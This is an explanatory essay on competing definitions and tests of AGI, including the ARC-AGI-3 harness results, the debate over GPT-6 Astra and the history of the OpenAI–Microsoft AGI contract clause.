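| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
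| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated rule for sorting cards | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall the name of someone met yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; answer factual questions without inventing anything | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0% | 4% |
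| Auditory processing | Say whether two made-up words rhyme | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Read, write and do simple sums quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

The framework is a collection of tasks with examples, not a fixed exam, and anyone can grade a system by hand using the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for developers to train on the answers, but two graders may arrive at different totals. The scores are for a model from 2023 and one from 2025, and OpenAI has since released much stronger systems.

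A theory based on differences between people may not suit machines, because it groups abilities that go together in people but need not do so in software. GPT-5 received full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories, a combination that a doctor would take as a sign of brain damage in a person. This weakens the case for these particular ten domains, but it strengthens the case for testing each one separately, since a good result in mathematics allows a reasonable guess about memory in a person but not in software.

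Hendrycks and colleagues say they are measuring "human-level AI, not economy-level AI", and that their score does not directly predict automation. They use the term "replacement AI" for systems that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. AGI as they define it could therefore easily arrive and change little at first. They also warn that some dangerous systems might come before AGI, such as an AI able to engineer a pandemic or attack a power grid, so the world could change a great deal before AGI arrives.

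### How an average can mislead

Suppose a system earns full marks in nine domains and nothing for long-term memory storage. Its total is 9 × 10% + 0%, or 90%. A second system that scores 90% in every domain also totals 90%. If we score each system by its weakest domain instead, the first gets 0% and the second still gets 90%.

The forgetful system might draft a contract as well as a good lawyer, but by the next morning it would have forgotten the client, the firm's preferences and the mistakes a colleague had pointed out. Somebody would have to brief it again every day, and it would be a poor choice for any job that depends on weeks of experience. Hendrycks and his colleagues discuss this case and compare it to amnesia. If a system with a score of 90% arrived and offices went on as before, its lack of memory might explain that better than managers' caution would.

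Scoring by the weakest domain also has drawbacks. GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both get 0%, although GPT-5's total is more than twice as high and it is plainly more useful. Gaps also matter more in some domains than in others. For example, a system that could not hear might still do most written work. Equal weights are also arbitrary. If memory storage counted for 30% and the other nine domains shared the rest, the forgetful system would score 70%. For these reasons, Hendrycks and his colleagues recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total.

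Developers can also work around a missing ability. They can use a model's working memory in place of long-term storage by putting a long record of earlier work into the text it reads before answering. They can also connect the model to a search engine so that it relies less on its unreliable recall. Hendrycks and his colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they give a brittle illusion of generality. A very long record takes a lot of computation to process, and they doubt that this approach can handle tasks that require weeks of context. An employer would probably not care whether a system remembered yesterday's meeting or looked it up in its notes, as long as the method worked.

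### Profiles without a total

Google DeepMind's newer framework is closer to the employer's view. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) want to test the whole system, including any tools built into it, for what it achieves rather than how. They admit that the same model will therefore seem more intelligent with better software around it, much as a person might with a calculator.

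One framework divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movements), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

Testers first give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that the system cannot have seen the answers, and an independent party should check them. A large sample of people then does the same tasks under the same conditions. Finally, the testers work out what percentage of the people the system outperforms on each faculty. This gives a profile of ten percentiles, which the framework does not add up. A system below the median on any faculty will probably struggle with some real work, while one above the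 median on all ten should do well in many settings.

The people in the sample should be representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education. *Levels of AGI*, which Legg and Morris also worked on, instead compares a system with adults who have the relevant skill. Suppose that 10 adults in a sample of 100 can program, and that a system programs better than five of them and all of the other 90. The system is at the 50th percentile of adults who can program, which is Competent in *Levels of AGI*, but at the 95th percentile of the whole sample. A percentile of the general population can therefore make a system look much stronger at a learned skill than a comparison with skilled people would.

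If the ten faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would beat the median on all of them, since the chance is a half multiplied by itself ten times. The faculties are related in people, so the real share would be larger, but it cannot exceed half of the sample. A system that passed would be more even in its abilities than a typical person.

The profiles that Burnell and colleagues published in March 2026 were hypothetical. Good tests existed for some faculties, but testing had large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. The researchers say that such tests cannot replace trials of a system in the setting where people will use it, and that those trials are the better guide to economic impact.

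### Intelligence as efficient learning

Except for Legg and Hutter's formula, all of these scales mainly measure how well a system performs. François Chollet, an AI researcher, objects to this approach. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises his 2019 argument that benchmarks measure skill, which developers can produce with enough training data without producing any general ability to reason. Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. If two programs play an unfamiliar game equally well, but one needed ten rounds of practice and the other ten million, the first is far more intelligent by this definition. A fair comparison must also account for what each program knew beforehand.

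Chollet's ARC-AGI tests are meant to measure this. Earlier versions used puzzles that most people find easy, but the best competition entry in 2025 solved 24% of the private set, according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026).

AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) describes ARC-AGI-3 as an interactive test in which a system enters an unfamiliar environment without any instructions in words. The system has to explore, infer the goal, work out how the environment behaves and plan its actions. Testers can then compare the number of actions it takes with the number people need. Trying actions at random might eventually reach the goal, but it would take far too many to count as efficient.

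Counting actions measures only part of Chollet's definition. The count would not show if one system used a thousand times as much computing power per action as another. The unfamiliar environments should prevent a system from relying on practice, but outsiders can rarely check whether its developers trained it on similar games. Scores also depend on the surrounding software. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, warns that a near-perfect score is not proof of AGI.

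If AGI means a highly efficient learner, it is harder to explain how it could arrive and change little at first. Firms are usually slow to adopt a new tool, partly because they have to rearrange their work around it. They would have to rearrange less for a system that could learn their habits in a few days, as a good new employee does. Patel had this kind of AGI in mind when he compared AGI to a capable immigrant. Learning a small game quickly is weak evidence that a system could learn a firm's habits, because an office has far more unwritten rules and it takes much longer there to find out whether a decision was right.

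### Whose level, and which tasks?

"Human level" can mean very different things. One definition collected in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) requires an AI to be better than the smartest humans at all cognitive skills, while Legg's minimal AGI only has to do what most people can. In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) argues that the phrase has no fixed reference point, since people differ in education, culture and the tools they use. He adds that people are not strictly general, because they are adapted to a fairly narrow range of tasks and fail at large sums that a calculator can do.

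A practical answer to the first complaint is to name the comparison group, as Burnell and colleagues do when they specify adults with an upper secondary education. Others may prefer a different group, but they can still see what the percentile means. Morris and colleagues treat human limitations as a reason to set the standard below perfection, since a machine can count as generally intelligent despite its failures if people do.

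Majumdar mainly argues that no single definition of AGI can hold in all circumstances. Whether a system is general depends on the set of tasks, how often each one comes up, the measure of success, and the time and computing power allowed. In his view, the claim that a system "is AGI" is undefined, rather than false, if it specifies none of these. He also proves that a tiny change in the mix of tasks can mean a system no longer counts as AGI.

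This is less damaging than it sounds. Suppose AGI requires success on 95% of tasks and a system achieves exactly 95%. If one task in a hundred changes from one it can do to one it cannot, its success rate falls to 94% and it is no longer AGI. But it is almost as useful as before, and a system that had started at 99% would still qualify. A slight change to every task is more worrying, because a system might then fail at nearly all of them. Testers can check for this by rewording the questions, as Hendrycks and his colleagues recommend.

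Majumdar also proves that no computer program can correctly decide, for every possible system, whether it is AGI. The same is true of almost any interesting question about what software will do, but engineers still test software, and the proof does not rule out estimating how often one system succeeds on a stated set of tasks. If a system succeeds on 950 of 1,000 tasks drawn at random from that set, its true success rate is very probably between 93% and 97%.

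Aguilera Briones argues that DeepMind's levels, the ten domains of Hendrycks and his colleagues, and Chollet's learning efficiency measure different things. "They are three quantities," he writes, so more careful measurement cannot reconcile them. To show this, he took the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and judged it by several definitions using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim held under a definition based on task performance, but not under DeepMind's levels, the ten domains or Chollet's definition. He could not reach a verdict under the economic definitions without evidence that AI was replacing workers. He did all the scoring himself, so the individual verdicts are tentative, but definitions that measure different things could easily produce different verdicts.

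He proposes that anyone relying on a definition ask who wrote it, who benefits from a particular result, who checks that result and who may change the threshold later. He does not try to choose a best definition. A company's definition is not wrong merely because the company gains from it, but a regulator or court would have good reason to want someone else to apply the test.

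## Has AGI already arrived?

At a press briefing on 3 September 2026, OpenAI presented a new model, GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended by saying, "Welcome to the AGI era." Fried (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that Brockman personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI, though he left users to decide whether Astra meets the definition. A few days later, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips OpenAI had used to train Astra, announced that "AGI has arrived" (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*).

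Neither of them said what test Astra had passed, and the AGI Society, a research association, points out that they also gave no definition or threshold. Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman called the term a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, 2026). Huang had already declared AGI once that year, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. That time he cited the popularity of AI agents, which is better evidence of demand than of ability. Altman had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

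OpenAI already had a definition of AGI in its Charter. It also has a benchmark for economically valuable work, GDPval, but reported no GDPval result for Astra, according to EconoTimes (2026).

### Astra against the proposed tests

A week after the launch, the AGI Society listed tests that researchers have proposed for general intelligence and compared them with the public evidence about Astra. It found that researchers have never agreed on a single test. The list starts with Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950 and includes Nilsson's employment test and the coffee test, usually credited to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a robot has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen.

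The comparison has large gaps. The Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for the imitation game and the Lovelace test, which requires a machine to create something its designers cannot explain. Nobody had directly tested Astra for several other proposed abilities. Missing results do not mean that Astra failed, but Brockman and Huang cannot count them as passes.

The Society also warns against crediting Astra with what other systems have done. Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A stronger internal model had found the proof, and Astra put it into a form that a computer could check. Only Astra's part counts if AGI has to be a single system, but the discovery counts too if a developer's whole collection of systems may qualify, as the plural "systems" in OpenAI's Charter allows.

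### The model or the whole system?

Astra's most publicised result was its score on ARC-AGI-3, the test of unfamiliar games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference comes mainly from the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game.

Between requests, the standard harness keeps only the notes the model saves and discards the rest of its reasoning. The other harness, a "provider adapter", preserves that reasoning and condenses it when the record gets long.

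ARC Prize also varied how much Astra reasoned before each move. With the standard harness, its score rose from 38.6% at medium effort to 62.7% at maximum effort, apparently because extra reasoning made up for some of the forgetting. With the adapter, it stayed above 98% throughout that range. The adapter was also cheaper, at about $19,000 for the best run compared with $26,000 for the standard harness, presumably because Astra did not have to work out the same things twice.

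Later models have similar gaps. The table combines standard scores from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, with the highest scores on ARC Prize's results list.

| Model | Standard harness | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google, October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic, November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI, November) | 70.3% | 100% |

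The choice of harness even changes which model comes first. Fable 5.2 leads with the standard harness, but GPT-6.2 Astra has the highest score overall.

In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described giving an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the same kind of memory. Sol then completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. According to The Decoder, OpenAI argued that a benchmark always measures a model together with its technical set-up. ARC Prize replied that it excludes provider-specific settings to keep the comparison fair.

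The title of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, goes too far. The harness's programmers would deserve the credit if it had contained the rules of the games, but it only preserves what the model has worked out for itself. Sol scored just 7.8% in the official test, and similar settings only tripled its results, so much of the improvement since then must come from a better model.

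But a harness can do much more than preserve reasoning. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) built a system around a freely available model, compressed to run on a single graphics card. The system tests guesses about a game's rules by making a few moves at a time, and keeps files of the rules it has confirmed and those it has ruled out. It scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of ARC Prize's competition. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scores 5.8% on ARC Prize's main list, although the two rankings are not directly comparable. Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices rather than to any single component.

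吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, treats both of Astra's scores as real. The lower score is closer to a measure of the model and the higher one to a measure of the whole system, and AI in ordinary use has memory and tools around it anyway. The whole system matters more for the effect on daily life, because that is what a firm would use. AGI might then arrive through better software around an existing model, without a launch. Two firms could also buy the same model and get very different results, and the one with the poorer set-up might reasonably conclude that little had changed.

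### Puzzles and paperwork

Astra's other results, which OpenAI reported and the AGI Society lists, vary much more. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems with definite answers. It scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of complex professional tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which 吴 considers closer to real office work. 吴 concludes that Astra approaches or surpasses people when the rules are clear and the answers are easy to check, but still fails often when a process is long and the goal is vague.

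This is plausible, but the percentages alone are not enough to establish it, because the tests differ in difficulty. Most people would score close to zero on FrontierMath's hardest tier, and 41.4% on AutomationBench could be a good or a bad result for an office worker. A comparison would require giving people the same tasks, as ARC Prize did with its games. Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels.

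If a system completes 59 tasks in 100 and an employer can't tell in advance which 41 it got wrong, somebody has to check all 100. 虎嗅网's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026) reports that Astra can do 12-hour jobs alone with 50% reliability, but only 70-minute jobs with 80% reliability. The same article describes a shop in San Francisco that an AI runs by itself. In its first four months, the shop lost $62,000 and fell behind on rent, and the AI approved staff leave indiscriminately. The shop opened before Astra's release, so its losses are evidence about somewhat older systems.

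AI models are quickly getting better at computer work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary computer programs, at about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol, released two months earlier, scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2, so the September figures for office work may already understate what its best public model can do.

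### General since 2023

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig of Stanford University think that AGI arrived long before Astra. They made this claim in a 2023 essay, on the grounds that the language models of the time could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. According to Musser, Agüera y Arcas calls language an "AGI-complete" task. To predict the next word in any text, a model has to learn a lot about the world as well as grammar, and people can then ask it for almost anything.

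One objection is that language and reasoning are separate in people. Someone with brain damage can lose the ability to speak or understand words and still do mathematics or play chess. Agüera y Arcas answers that language models have no such clean division, and that they can use other programs for tasks they do poorly.

His argument is strong if AGI only has to be broad. But the definitions based on work or on mental abilities also require good answers, and a system that can be asked for anything may still answer badly. If Agüera y Arcas and Norvig are right, AGI has existed for at least three years, and Altman was right that most people's lives would go on much as before when it arrived.

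The consultancy Forrester says AGI arrived in 2026. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, it says that Astra, in the right harness, meets a definition the firm published 13 months earlier. It calls this level "competent AGI", the lowest of four stages. Forrester sells advice on preparing for the later stages, but its verdict is easier to check than Brockman's or Huang's because it published its definition in advance.

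### What the critics find missing

Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objects to how much AI systems need to read and compute. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person and learn better from far less reading. A machine that learned exactly as efficiently as people do would fail this standard. ARC Prize sets a lower standard, defining AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Even by that definition, Astra's record is mixed. It learned the games in fewer moves than most people, but only with thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

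ARC Prize found that Astra turned each game into compact logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them. 虎嗅网 notes that Astra discards this shorthand afterwards and cannot build on it in the next task. It therefore does not become more experienced with work, as a new employee would.

Goertzel has used Astra and says it does only what he could do himself, but faster. He also finds that it lacks a creative spark. This is a good objection to calling Astra superintelligent. It is a weaker objection to calling Astra a minimal AGI in Legg's sense, because a minimal AGI only has to do what most people can, and most people could not do Goertzel's work at all. ARC Prize is preparing a fourth test, planned for early 2027, which Faisal says will require systems to come up with new ideas as well as apply known ones.

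Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales's AI institute, told Information Age he was very confident that someone could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. ARC Prize itself declined to call Astra AGI. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of generative AI, was more impressed than usual. He had argued for nearly a decade that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, and Astra builds them. But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Marcus says nobody knows how robust this ability is, and he expects many failures on open-ended real-world tasks.

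### The ten-task bet

Marcus has a more exact test, which comes from a bet he made in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They agreed in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* that success at eight of ten tasks would be strong evidence that AI had become general.

| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film, including its jokes and twists; understand a new novel in the same way; write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts; learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours |
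| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description |
| The most proficient people | Write books that could win a Pulitzer Prize; write screenplays that could win an Oscar; make discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize; turn published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses if AI can do eight of these by the end of 2027. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses. Brundage therefore needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even on average. In an early forecast on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, however, 54 participants gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning.

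The judges will decide the bet on how things stand at the end of 2027. On the day of Astra's launch, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. That assessment now looks too harsh for several of them. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are relevant to the video-game task, though those games are small and turn-based. Its work on the Navier–Stokes proof is the kind of conversion the last task requires, but a clarification of the bet suggests that an AI would need to succeed with 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. The mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, has since proved the Riemann hypothesis, and Faisal mentions the proof among the year's results. The proof is surely important enough for the discovery task, but under the bet the AI must make the discovery with little or no human involvement.

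Brundage loses if AI fails more than two of the ten tasks. If the judges find no prizewinning books or screenplays, AI must succeed at all eight remaining tasks, including the discoveries. An ordinary adult would manage perhaps four of the ten, so a system could fail this test and still be as general as most people.

Passing it would not require any change in daily life either. The judges will ask whether a task is technically feasible with, say, a million dollars of computing and ten weeks of one person's effort, even if nobody has done it commercially. A legal brief could therefore count even if it cost a million dollars to produce, which is more than a law firm would pay.

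### Why can't they agree?

Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that Astra has not achieved AGI because no definition is stable enough to judge it by. OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans", for example, does not specify which humans, at which tasks, or with which tools.

People agree about whether many systems would count as AGI, whereas we would expect them to disagree about almost all cases if the concept had always been incoherent. Almost everyone would say that a chess computer is not AGI, and that a single system that did every job, including physical ones, better than any person would be. People disagree about the systems in between. Many useful words have disputed cases like these. For example, nobody can say on which day a child becomes an adult without consulting the law.

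Geoffrey Irving, who has worked on AI safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, offers a different explanation: a destination that is clear from afar looks vague up close. The history of the term fits this fairly well. In 2002 Goertzel and his co-editor could adopt the name without settling how much breadth or skill it required, because every existing system fell far short by any measure. Those details began to matter only when systems came close to AGI.

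But while AGI was far off, it was also easy to miss real differences between definitions. Gubrud meant machines that could replace people in industry and war, while Legg and Hutter meant a high score across all possible environments. With Astra, such differences affect whether AGI has arrived. Someone who always meant quick learning in unfamiliar situations can reasonably think that AGI is here or very near, while someone who meant doing most paid work can reasonably think that it is not. Better tests would tell them more about Astra, but they would still disagree about what counts as AGI.

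The commentary in 虎嗅网 argues that AGI cannot have arrived, because the dispute would be over if Astra had really crossed the threshold. But if Irving is right, people would argue both before and after a system crossed it. They may also keep moving the threshold. Musser recalls that after machines won at chess and Go, the field redrew the boundary to exclude them. The inference works better for a much stronger system. If a system could do every remote job better than anybody, few people would still be debating what to call it, so the continuing dispute is fair evidence that no public system is that capable.

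## Why have AI companies changed how they use the term?

When Brockman welcomed reporters to the "AGI era" in September 2026, his words had no legal effect. A year earlier, a formal declaration of AGI would have changed who could use and sell OpenAI's technology under its agreement with Microsoft, its largest backer. The two companies rewrote that agreement several times, and over the same years their executives went from promising AGI to playing down the term.

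### The AGI clause

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. In the announcement, Brockman wrote that OpenAI would cover its computing costs by licensing some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner (OpenAI, 2019). He described AGI as a system that could master more fields than any one person, each to the level of a world expert, "like a tool which combines the skills of Curie, Turing, and Bach".

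The contract set a different standard. It became public in 2026 as an exhibit in a lawsuit against OpenAI by Elon Musk, one of the company's co-founders. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* quotes the contract's definition, which is almost identical to the one in OpenAI's Charter. VentureBeat reported that the six members of OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when the company had attained AGI. Microsoft would then have kept its rights to earlier models but had none to the AGI itself, which OpenAI could have withheld or sold through someone else.

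According to The Decoder, the original purpose was to keep a potentially powerful technology out of commercial use. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that licensing earlier technology was a way to pay for AGI. But declaring AGI would have been risky for OpenAI too, because it would have antagonised the company that supplied most of its money. GeekWire found in court documents that Microsoft had contributed 85% of the limited partners' investment, which gave it an effective veto over changes to OpenAI's structure.

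Willison (2026) points out in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that a contract that depends on AGI needs a more concrete definition than the Charter's wording. He quotes a December 2024 report by The Information that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a financial threshold in 2023. Under the reported agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion.

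This figure came from OpenAI's structure, which limited how much its investors could earn. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, had written in 2019 that the limit was "larger than 90% of public companies" and hardly constraining, according to GeekWire. Under the profit definition, OpenAI could not cut Microsoft off until its systems could earn enough to pay these investors in full. That would have suited Microsoft, whose planning documents from early 2023 set a target return of $92 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). OpenAI could no longer have left early by declaring that a capable but unprofitable model was AGI.

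The profit definition is a poor measure of intelligence. A popular chatbot with no new abilities might meet it if enough people paid for the service, while a system as good as any scientist might not if competition kept its price low. The words "ability to generate" are also open to dispute, because the profits need not have been earned yet. Somebody would have to forecast them, and OpenAI and Microsoft would have had opposing interests in that forecast.

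By December 2024, OpenAI was considering dropping the clause. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, says the aim was to let Microsoft keep investing after AGI. The clause let OpenAI end Microsoft's access, but it had also made it harder to raise money, because few investors would put in billions if success might cut them off from the product. Altman said at a New York Times conference that if OpenAI had known it would need so much investment, "we would have picked a different structure".

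In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to new terms that made a declaration of AGI less consequential, though it still mattered. Until then, OpenAI alone could decide that it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that it would do so too soon, according to Fortune (2025). Under the new terms, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032 even if AGI came first (OpenAI, 2025).

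Microsoft still had a lot to lose if the panel agreed. Its rights to OpenAI's technology would no longer be exclusive, and neither would the right of Azure, its cloud service, to offer OpenAI's models to developers. It would lose access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which it could otherwise keep through 2030. OpenAI could also stop sharing revenue with Microsoft. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* puts that share at 20%, and GeekWire puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at more than $20 billion. At that level of sales, a verified declaration would have saved OpenAI roughly $4 billion a year.

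Microsoft would have recovered part of this through its 27% stake in OpenAI. A declaration would also apparently have freed it from a limit on the computing power it could use to build AGI with OpenAI's technology. On balance, though, OpenAI had a financial reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft had one to delay. The panel was supposed to settle the matter, but The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* complained that the companies had announced neither its members nor its criteria. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* reported that Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had no shared definition or timeline when they appeared together on a podcast.

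On 27 February 2026, when OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that their contract's definition of AGI and the process for confirming it were unchanged, but did not repeat the definition (OpenAI, 2026). A declaration that AGI had been reached would therefore still have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue.

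Under the terms that Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April, reaching AGI would no longer end OpenAI's payments to Microsoft. They continue through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI may sell its products through any cloud provider. Willison concluded that the AGI clause was dead. Siegler reports that Brockman confirmed this in September, when he said the term "AGI" was no longer tied to a contractual trigger.

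OpenAI negotiated an end to exclusivity and a limit on its payments, which is much of what it could have gained by declaring AGI. Microsoft gained income that a declaration could not cut off, and it stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue. Under the published terms, neither company now gains or loses anything if OpenAI says it has built AGI.

### From AGI to superintelligence

OpenAI's staff used to treat AGI almost as a cause. Fortune (2025) reports that the head of sales called her team "AGI Sherpas" and that Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, led researchers in campfire chants of "Feel the AGI!" Other companies were similarly enthusiastic about the term. Microsoft published a paper that found "sparks of AGI" in GPT-4, Elon Musk founded xAI to build AGI, and Mark Zuckerberg committed Meta to "building full general intelligence".

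Altman began to distance himself from the term at the end of 2024. Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AGI is becoming a "less useful term"* reports his view that the term became less useful as systems got closer to AGI, because some people would apply it to something like OpenAI's o1 model while others meant true superintelligence. In January 2025 he called AGI "a very sloppy term". PYMNTS's *Sam Altman* quotes him explaining that each of OpenAI's five levels would count as AGI to some people. By August he was calling AGI "not a super useful term".

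Altman kept using the term, however. In a Forbes profile in February 2026, he said that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". A few days later he called this "a spiritual statement, not a literal one" and said that AGI would still take many medium-sized breakthroughs, as *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI* recounts. Brockman similarly called AGI a "spiritual concept" in September. Shortly before that, Altman had dismissed AGI as a marketing term and said that declaring it would have no significance. He told the Sources podcast that people at OpenAI talked much more about a "continuous ramp of superintelligence", Information Age reports.

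In February 2025, Nadella said that AI companies crediting themselves with an AGI milestone was "just nonsensical benchmark hacking". The complaint is reasonable, since a developer can choose the tests on which its own model does well. But Nadella also had a commercial reason to play down such announcements, because OpenAI could still declare AGI on its own at the time, and Microsoft stood to lose its rights if that happened.

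OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft adopted superintelligence as a goal in 2025. In January, Sam Altman wrote in a blog post that OpenAI was beginning to aim beyond AGI. Meta gathered its AI work into a division called Meta Superintelligence Labs that summer. Microsoft set up a superintelligence team in November, about a week after its new agreement with OpenAI allowed it to pursue AGI independently. Companies did not always change their plans when they changed the term. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, Altman described the aim as "very capable AI, AGI, superintelligence", as if the differences hardly mattered.

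If AGI has arrived, or is about to, a company that needs investors must have a more distant goal to justify its next round of spending. Superintelligence provides one, though it is no easier to define than AGI. The term is also starting to be used officially. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reported in October 2026 that the Trump administration was setting up its first system for policing "superintelligence" developers. If legal duties come to depend on that label, companies may have as much reason to argue over it as OpenAI and Microsoft had to argue over AGI.

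### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Amodei speaks of "powerful AI" rather than AGI, a term he considers overhyped, according to Briefly's *Do You Feel the AGI Yet?*. He still forecasts something very similar. A Fortune (2025) article that treats the milestone as AGI quotes him as saying it "could come as early as 2026". His choice of words is therefore weak evidence of how soon he expects capable systems or how large he thinks their effects will be.

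Google DeepMind has kept the term and tried to define it more precisely, with its levels of AGI and Legg's minimal and full stages. Demis Hassabis, the company's chief executive, once told reporters that the world was "on the cusp" of AGI, and more recently that it might take another decade. He may have changed his forecast, or he may consider a decade short enough to fit both statements.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic depends on outside investors and is preparing to sell shares to the public. It has raised enormous sums while its chief executive avoided the word AGI, so a company evidently does not need the word to attract money. Google DeepMind's parent company can pay for research out of its profits, and DeepMind's usage has been steadier than OpenAI's. This fits the idea that needing outside money makes a company's usage less stable, but with so few companies the pattern may be a coincidence.

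### What explains the change?

Many researchers suspect commercial motives and, according to Fortune, regard the companies' claims about AGI as marketing. Predictions of AGI help to justify hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. Walsh, the Australian AI researcher who doubted that Astra was AGI, told Information Age that OpenAI needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. When Brockman announced the AGI era, investors valued OpenAI at more than $852 billion, the company had a new model to sell, and his announcement no longer had any consequences under the contract.

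This explanation is hard to test because OpenAI had reasons both to declare AGI and to avoid declaring it, so almost any remark can be made to fit. While the clause was in force, declaring AGI might have freed OpenAI from obligations to Microsoft. But in 2025 OpenAI also needed Microsoft's consent to restructure, and GeekWire reports that a large investment led by SoftBank depended on the restructuring. Starting a fight over AGI that year would have been reckless. The early months of 2026 are a better test. The restructuring was complete, and a verified declaration would have saved OpenAI billions, yet Altman withdrew his remark to Forbes within days. If money alone had determined what he said about AGI, he would have had good reason to stand by it. He may have feared a dispute with Microsoft or a refusal by the panel, or he may simply have thought the remark was untrue.

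Altman's explanation, that the term becomes less useful as systems approach AGI, does not depend on his company's interests. It also fits the behaviour of people who had less to gain. Google DeepMind researchers proposed levels of AGI in 2023, more than a year before Altman called the term sloppy, and Irving similarly observed that the destination looks vague from close up. Some listeners may count o1 as AGI while others accept only superintelligence, so a company that uses the term without defining it will mislead somebody.

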